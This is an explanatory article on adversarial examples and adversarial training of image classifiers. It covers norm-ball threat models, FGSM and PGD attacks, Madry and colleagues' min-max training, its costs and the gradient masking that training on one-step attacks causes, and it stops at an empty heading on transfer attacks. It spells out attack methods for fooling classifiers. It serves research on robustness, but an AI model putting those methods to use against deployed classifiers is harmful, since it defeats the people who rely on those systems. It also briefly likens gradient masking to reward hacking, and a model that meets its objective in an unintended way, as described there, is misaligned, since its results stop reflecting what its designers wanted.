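# Adversarial training against bounded perturbations, and how well it resists attacks transferred from other models

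## What are adversarial examples, and what does robustness within a norm ball mean?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. The best-known examples are photographs. For instance, an attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture of a panda, and a network that had recognised the panda now labels it as something else, while the picture looks the same to a person. Systems for speech recognition, translation and malware detection have the same weakness. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs chosen to mislead it.

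Any claim about how well a defence works depends on how far the attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows about the model. Researchers call a statement of these conditions a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claimed defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

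An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The raw scores z₁, …, z_K are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and people read these as probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the largest score.

A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Standard training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

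Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Nudging every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss makes the correct label less probable, until the model ranks another class higher.

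### The discovery

Spammers were evading filters by misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones long before anybody worried about image recognition. Earlier studies of such evasion covered only linear classifiers and a few related kinds, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, including neural networks. The attack starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score, so that the sample looks more legitimate to the classifier. If a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the starting point, the attack moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. This method easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files.

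At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly labelled.

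The same paper gave evidence that adversarial examples carry over between models trained on different images, though the effect was weak unless the perturbation was larger than needed to fool the first model. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples made with the smallest distortion that fooled a network trained on one half produced a 5.9% error rate on a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

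Papers differ in how they credit the discovery of adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation, while Carlini and colleagues cite both 2013 papers together.

### Norms, balls and budgets

To limit the attacker, researchers need a number for the size of a change. Write the change as a vector δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry per coordinate of the input. Three norms recur throughout the literature on adversarial training:

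- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.

The norm ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen norm, where ε is the perturbation budget. A classifier is robust at x within that ball if it gives the correct label to every input in it.

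Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image by at most eight, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, whose images are larger.

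Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 coordinates. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to shift every coordinate by that amount, which produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for the same images. Conversely, the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to shift one coordinate by half its range and leave the rest unchanged, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

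### Why a norm ball?

Researchers would like to describe the set of images that look the same to a person, or at least the set that a person would give the same label. Nobody has a formula for either set, so researchers use a norm ball as a stand-in they can compute.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early justification based on the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per colour value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. This argument does not cover changes as large as 8/255. Budgets of that size rest instead on the assumption, stated by Croce and colleagues, that ε is small enough for the true label to be expected to stay the same everywhere in the ball.

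The norm ball is a poor model of human vision. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Other changes are small in norm but large to a viewer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of erasing a few important edges.

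Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel norms match what people notice. They asked people to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed their attention checks. One comparison changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At equal strength, both changes have the same size under any pixel p-norm, so people would notice them at the same strength if these norms matched perception. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had done so.

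This is good evidence against calling a norm ball "the set of imperceptible changes". It counts less against the weaker claim that a person would still name the same object, because participants reported when they noticed a difference, not when they would have changed the label.

The better argument for norm balls is practical, since they make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. They acknowledge that a model that withstands these changes may still fail against that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from a given original, and found no compelling example. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and pirates who stream a boxing match are willing to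 crop the picture. Robustness within a norm ball is best treated as a minimum requirement that falls well short of security.

### A linear example

A classifier with three input features can show why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Its score is w·x + b, with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5), and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. Suppose an input has a score of 0.3. Its margin, the distance from its score to zero, is then also 0.3. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, which allows each feature to change by up to 0.1.

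To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each coordinate by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight: the first down, the second up, the third down. The score falls by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35 to −0.05, so the answer flips to "no". In general, the largest change in the score within an ℓ∞ ball is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3.5.

This input would be safe with the same ε in the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, because neither ball allows a shift as large as 0.3. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 allows a shift of 0.1 times the Euclidean length of w, or about 0.23. An ℓ1 ball of the same radius allows 0.1 times the largest single weight, or 0.2.

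With n weights of average size m, the largest shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. For 3,072 coordinates, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why random noise is such a weak attack. Margins may also grow with n, so high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable.

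Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after a perturbation with ε = 0.25. This ε is much larger than 8/255, but people can still read the digits easily, since nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to explain their adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against this being the full explanation, because networks were markedly less linear along a gradient-sign attack than along a random direction. The linear example shows how many tiny changes add up, but it does not settle why trained networks are so sensitive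 to them.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. Biggio and colleagues called this setting "perfect knowledge". Most evaluations of defences assume it, because a leaked secret cannot be made secret again. Carlini and colleagues take this principle from cryptography, where designers assume that the opponent knows the whole system except for a key that is easy to replace.

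A transfer attack does not require the target's weights. The attacker trains or downloads another model, called the surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it with full access, and then submits them to the target. Biggio and colleagues also tested a version of this attack, in which an attacker with "limited knowledge" gathers data of the same kind as the target's training data and fits a surrogate to it. There are several competing explanations for why examples computed on one model can fool another.

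In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses the outputs to improve the perturbation. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes score-based attacks, which need the target's scores, from decision-based attacks, which need only the final label. The drawback of query attacks is the number of queries they require. According to Carlini and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may take more than 100,000 queries.

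Many papers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box". An attacker can also combine the two by querying the target to label the surrogate's training data. In principle, a white-box attacker can do everything a transfer or query attacker can, so true white-box robustness implies robustness to both, but the reverse does not follow.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. Most studies count a failure only if the model classified the original input correctly, but some count any change of label.

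If a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images, and an attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those 900, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 44% if the study divides by the 900 images the model first labeled correctly, and 40% if it divides by all 1,000. Readers therefore can't convert a success rate into a robust accuracy unless the study states its denominator.

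The robust accuracy of 50% is only an upper bound. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no perturbation in the ball causes an error, and there are too many perturbations to check them all. Within 8/255, a single CIFAR-10 image may have up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for networks of useful size. An attack searches the ball for a perturbation that causes an error. If it finds one, the model has failed on that image, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that it is often far below the true value.

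Measured robustness can be much higher than true robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

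## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on altered copies of the training images, instead of on the originals as in standard training. The trainer makes these copies by attacking the network in its current state. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem. The networks they trained kept much of their accuracy under white-box attack.

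### The min-max problem

Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on an input x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has altered each input:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and their labels. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds, for each input, the perturbation δ in the norm ball that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this kind since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

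A small enough worst-case loss guarantees robustness. A cross-entropy loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, so no other class can outrank it. If the largest loss in the ball around x is below this threshold, no perturbation in the ball changes the predicted label. The guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. However, it requires the true maximum loss, and an attack can only give a lower bound on that maximum.

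### Two ways to search the ball

The simplest attack treats the loss as if it were linear near x and, as in the example with three features, moves every coordinate by the full ε, here in the direction of its gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM needs only one gradient, but it relies on the gradient at x across the whole ball. In a deep network, the gradient can change a good deal between x and the edge of the ball.

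Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the norm ball to the nearest point in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. The ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every coordinate moves by the same amount, which makes the step size easy to choose. For ℓ2 attacks, Mądry and colleagues stepped along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

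### One pixel through seven steps

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. With this budget, the colour value of 120 from the earlier example can range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start adds 1, and the gradient at this coordinate is positive for five steps and then negative for two.

| Step | Gradient sign | Value after the step | Value after projection |
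|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 121 |
| 1 | + | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 4 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 5 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | − | 124 | 124 |

Projection has an effect only at steps 4 and 5, when the value would otherwise leave the permitted range. The gradient's sign can flip at step 6 because the attack is also changing the other 3,071 values, and the best direction for this one depends on them. With a positive gradient at 120, FGSM would have moved the value to 128 in its single step.

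Seven steps of size 2 cover a distance of 14, while the permitted range, from 112 to 128, is 16 wide. A value that starts at 112 and rises at every step therefore ends at 126, short of the upper edge. If the gradient's sign stays positive, projection affects only starting values above 114, which make up seven-eighths of the range. Implementations usually also clip to valid pixel values, so a colour value of 252 can rise only to 255.

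### The training loop

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the ordinary procedure for training a network. One round runs as follows:

1. Take a minibatch, which is a small random batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random offset between −ε and ε to every colour value.
3. Run the network on the perturbed images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, with the weights held fixed.
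4. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the perturbation back into the ball.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken all its steps.
6. Hold the finished perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
7. Go on to the next minibatch.

The trainer can't prepare the perturbed images in advance, because each update to the weights changes which perturbations do harm. Attackers often run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result, but Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts during training. Training uses each image many times, and the attack begins from a new random point each time.

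### Does PGD find the worst perturbation?

The loss of a deep network may have many local maxima within one norm ball, and an attack that follows the gradient uphill stops at whichever one it reaches. Earlier researchers had considered the inner problem intractable and used linear approximations such as FGSM instead.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point affects the loss it reaches. Using five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This held for both standard and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. In shorter runs, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps.

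The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random pairs of points in the ball, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of them, so they were distinct peaks of similar height. This is encouraging for training because, if nearly every peak is about as high as the others, a trainer loses little by using the first one PGD finds.

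The evidence is limited because it comes from only ten images and all the searches followed gradients. The paper acknowledges that a much higher but narrow peak could exist where no gradient leads to it.

A high loss also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that an attack that maximises the cross-entropy may miss a perturbation that changes the label. In their example with ten classes, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The loss is about 2.2, although the label is still correct. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the label wrong with a loss of only about 0.7. An attack that looks for the highest loss picks the first perturbation,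 so the model appears to have withstood the attack.

A worst-case cross-entropy loss below 0.69 would still rule out every error in the ball, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual min-max problem loses all guarantees of robustness. Their objection matters where the worst-case loss is higher, as it is for many CIFAR-10 test images. They propose that the attacker instead maximise the gap between the logit of a wrong class and that of the correct one, trying each wrong class in turn, while the trainer still minimises the cross-entropy. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, so having the attacker maximise cross-entropy seems to reduce final robust accuracy only a little.

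### Why train on the perturbed input?

Each weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. The usual justification for ignoring this dependence is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Let φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), the largest loss in the ball around one input x. The trainer needs the gradient of φ. Danskin's theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, as a norm ball is, and that the loss is differentiable in the weights θ for every δ, with a gradient that is continuous in θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of φ then equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The trainer can therefore find δ* and train on x + δ* as ordinary data.

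A toy problem with a single weight w illustrates the theorem. The loss is wδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is δ* = w and the largest loss is w²/2, whose slope with respect to w is 0.6 at w = 0.6. With δ held at 0.6, the loss is 0.6w − 0.18, whose slope is also 0.6. The two slopes agree because δ* is at the top of a peak, where a tiny shift in δ hardly changes the loss.

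Real networks break the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. These create kinks in the loss, where it isn't differentiable. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, create more. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are harmless in practice because they occupy no volume, so training will almost never land on one.

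A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum rather than the highest point in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem then does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that one can shrink the ball to a region in which the local maximum is the highest point and apply the theorem there. The update then reduces the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but not necessarily the worst loss in the whole ball. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how another perturbation may become the worst one after the update, with a higher loss than the old one had. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a search that stops far below the maximum can also point the weight update in a misleading direction.

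The uniqueness condition caused the most trouble. If several perturbations tie for the worst, φ may have no gradient, and the theorem gives only its slope in each direction. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary for this case, stating that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations reduces φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

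One of them, Cevher, gives a one-line version in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be wδ, again with δ between −1 and 1. The largest loss is |w|, which is smallest at w = 0, where every δ ties with a loss of zero. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. With δ fixed there, the loss is w and its slope is 1, so the trainer lowers w. But any move away from zero increases |w|, whatever the step size. The proof of the corollary correctly established that φ rises in the direction of the gradient. The next step, that φ must fall in the opposite direction, does not follow when there are ties, as in this example, where |w| rises in both directions from zero.

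The inner problem looks tractable because its many separate peaks were found to have similar heights, but this also makes near-ties likely, though exact ties should be rarer. With a near-tie, the theorem still gives the right direction for an extremely small step, but a step of ordinary size may lower one peak while another overtakes it.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples into one update. On CIFAR-10 it increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than ordinary PGD training. However, PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why. The case for the ordinary PGD update is therefore mainly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained their networks, the loss on adversarial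 examples fell steadily, as it would if the updates were reducing the worst-case loss.

### White-box results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. The same design had reached 99.2% with standard training, but FGSM alone cut that to 6.4%.

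They then attacked the adversarially trained network with increasing effort. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps, and 91.8% under one run of 100 steps. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100 steps. Each increase in effort uncovered more errors, so 89.3% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The MNIST network succeeds partly because the pixels in its images are mostly close to black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds that discard every pixel below a certain brightness. A change of up to 0.3 leaves blank pixels at 0.3 or less and ink at 0.7 or more, so a threshold between the two removes the perturbation. The network's accuracy fell sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded 0.3. Thresholding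 doesn't work for colour photographs because they are full of intermediate values.

The researchers used two networks on CIFAR-10. One was a residual network, a deep design in which shortcut connections carry signals past groups of layers, and the other was a version with layers ten times as wide. The attacks had a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and each cell of the table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

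| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Simple, adversarial | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network had a similar accuracy, 46.8%, under a 30-step attack that maximised the gap between wrong and correct logits. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later training recipes have improved on it.

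The researchers also trained both networks on FGSM examples alone. Those networks classified more than 90% of FGSM-perturbed images correctly but none of the PGD-perturbed ones, which shows that robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training.

### Why robust networks need more capacity

Capacity is roughly how complicated a function a network can represent. Mądry and colleagues illustrate its role with two groups of points on a plane that a straight line can separate. An ℓ∞ ball in two dimensions is a square, so a robust classifier must separate whole squares centred on the points. The straight line cuts through some of these squares, and only a more complicated boundary keeps every square on the correct side.

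Experiments on MNIST tested the effect of network size. They started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size up to a factor of 16. Training could reach a lower worst-case loss with larger networks. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same digit for every image, although standard training could make them accurate.

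The min-max problem helps to explain this collapse. A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its answer. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, its loss is about 2.3 on every image, and the attacker can't raise it. A small network whose output depends on the image may have a higher worst-case loss, in which case the constant output is the better solution to the min-max problem.

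Larger capacity helped less on CIFAR-10 than the training figures suggest. Making the network ten times as wide reduced its average loss on adversarial versions of the training images from 1.11 to 0.022. That corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class, so the wide network had almost solved its training problem, at least against the PGD attack it trained on. But on new images, its accuracy under the 20-step attack was only 2.1 percentage points higher than the simple network's. Most of its errors on new images under attack therefore came from a failure to generalise from the training images. The guarantee in the min-max problem covers only the data over which the loss is averaged, which in practice is a finite training sample.

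### What the training costs

The inner loop accounts for most of the computation. Standard training computes one gradient per minibatch, for the weights, and adversarial training with K attack steps computes K more, for the images. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or eight times as much in the seven-step CIFAR-10 setting. They measured 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, for seven-step adversarial training, a ratio of about 6.9.

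The estimate is slightly too high because computing a gradient for the images takes less work than computing one for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measures the work in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on a batch. An attack step takes about two forward passes, and a standard training step takes about three. By this count, seven attack steps and a weight update take 17 forward passes, or 5.7 times as many as standard training. The same paper puts training with ten attack steps at 27 forward passes, or nine times the standard number, which includes extra work for a loss function that compares the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images.

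Increasing computation by a factor of seven is tolerable for small photographs but was a serious obstacle for ImageNet, where one early effort used 53 GPUs and another used 128. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss. They train on each minibatch several times in a row, update the weights and perturbation together each time, and make fewer passes through the data to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The network reached 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the seven-step method.

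Ordinary engineering reduced training time further. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic from fast-training competitions. On a different network, they completed seven-step PGD training in 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. They also revived single-step training with a random start, which is even faster but can fail abruptly.

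### The first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Because the final losses clustered tightly, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compare this to modern cryptography, which protects only against opponents with limited computing power.

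The comparison with cryptography makes PGD look stronger than it is. Cryptographers limit an opponent's computation but not its method. The first-order adversary is restricted in its method, and a real attacker can choose another. The conjecture also concerns how high a loss an attack can reach, which Robey and colleagues showed is not quite the same as whether it can cause an error. It also doesn't specify how many steps or restarts count as a thorough search, and the MNIST network kept losing accuracy as both increased.

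The conjecture is unproven, so De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, class adversarial training as an empirical defence. Certified defences, by contrast, come with guarantees of robustness. Practitioners still favour adversarial training, partly because, according to Wong and colleagues, certified methods could guarantee less robustness than adversarial training achieved in tests.

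Mądry and colleagues found a case in which PGD made a network look more robust than it was. They trained an MNIST network only against ℓ∞ perturbations, then attacked it with ℓ2 ones. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change what digit a person would read. An attack that used only the network's final labels, not its gradients, showed that the network was far more fragile. The likely cause was the threshold filters, which can flatten the loss so that its gradient no longer points towards harmful perturbations that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

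## Why does training on weak attacks give false robustness?

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network masked its gradients against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used to train it. Training on a one-step attack such as FGSM can cause a worse form of gradient masking, in which the network withstands the attack it trained on and almost no others. Anyone who then tests the network with that same attack will measure high robustness that the network does not have.

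### Two ways to reach a low loss

FGSM training replaces the inner maximisation of the min-max problem with a single gradient step, which produces the input x_FGSM. The trainer then minimises the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y). Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible enough network can bring this average close to zero in two very different ways.

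In the solution the trainer wants, the one-step attack comes close to the worst perturbation in the ball, and even the worst perturbation does little harm:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the degenerate solution, the loss at x_FGSM is also close to zero, but the true maximum is far higher:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which solution the network has reached. The degenerate solution exists because FGSM uses the gradient of the network being trained, so changing the weights can lower the loss by weakening the attack without making the network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

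A small bend in the loss near the original input can make FGSM miss a damaging perturbation. Suppose the input has one coordinate, the perturbation budget is 1, and the loss is 0.10 at the original input. To the right, the loss rises to 0.12 at δ = 0.05 and then falls to 0 at δ = 1. To the left, it dips to 0.08 at δ = −0.05 and then climbs to 3 at δ = −1. The gradient at the original input points right, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is 0, and misses the damaging perturbation at δ = −1. An attack that computes its gradient at δ = −0.5 steps left and finds it.

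### Label leaking

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples alone. It classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly, more than the 90.3% it reached on unaltered ones, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. Its average loss on the FGSM training examples was 0.0056, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.4% for the correct class, so it had almost completely met its training objective.

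An attack should make images harder to classify, so higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones indicates a problem, which researchers call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues attribute the effect to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. They add that FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train on when the perturbation budget is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across all allowed perturbations.

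### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues found the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. The one-step attack used in its training pushes the image towards the class that the network considers least likely. Gradient masking occurred even though this attack doesn't use the correct label.

The researchers also devised a randomised one-step attack, which they called R+FGSM. It first moves every coordinate by α in a random direction, to escape any ripples close to the original input. It then computes the gradient at the new point x′ and spends the rest of the budget on one step:

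x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sgn(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The table compares Kurakin and colleagues' network with an undefended one of the same design. All the attacks target the least likely class with a perturbation limit of 16/256, and the randomised version uses half of that limit for the random step.

| Attack | Error, undefended | Error, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
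| One step, transferred from an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The one-step white-box attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate by less than five percentage points, which made the network look nearly robust. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps did more damage than a random step followed by a gradient step on the undefended network, but less on the adversarially trained one. For the first step of an attack on the trained network, the gradient at the original image was therefore a worse guide than a random direction.

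Adversarial training made the attack itself weaker when computed on the trained network, rather than merely teaching the network to recognise one kind of perturbation. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing a 31.1% error rate on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended Inception v3. The loss around each image had not become flat either, because the average gradient was longer in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10).

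### When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack

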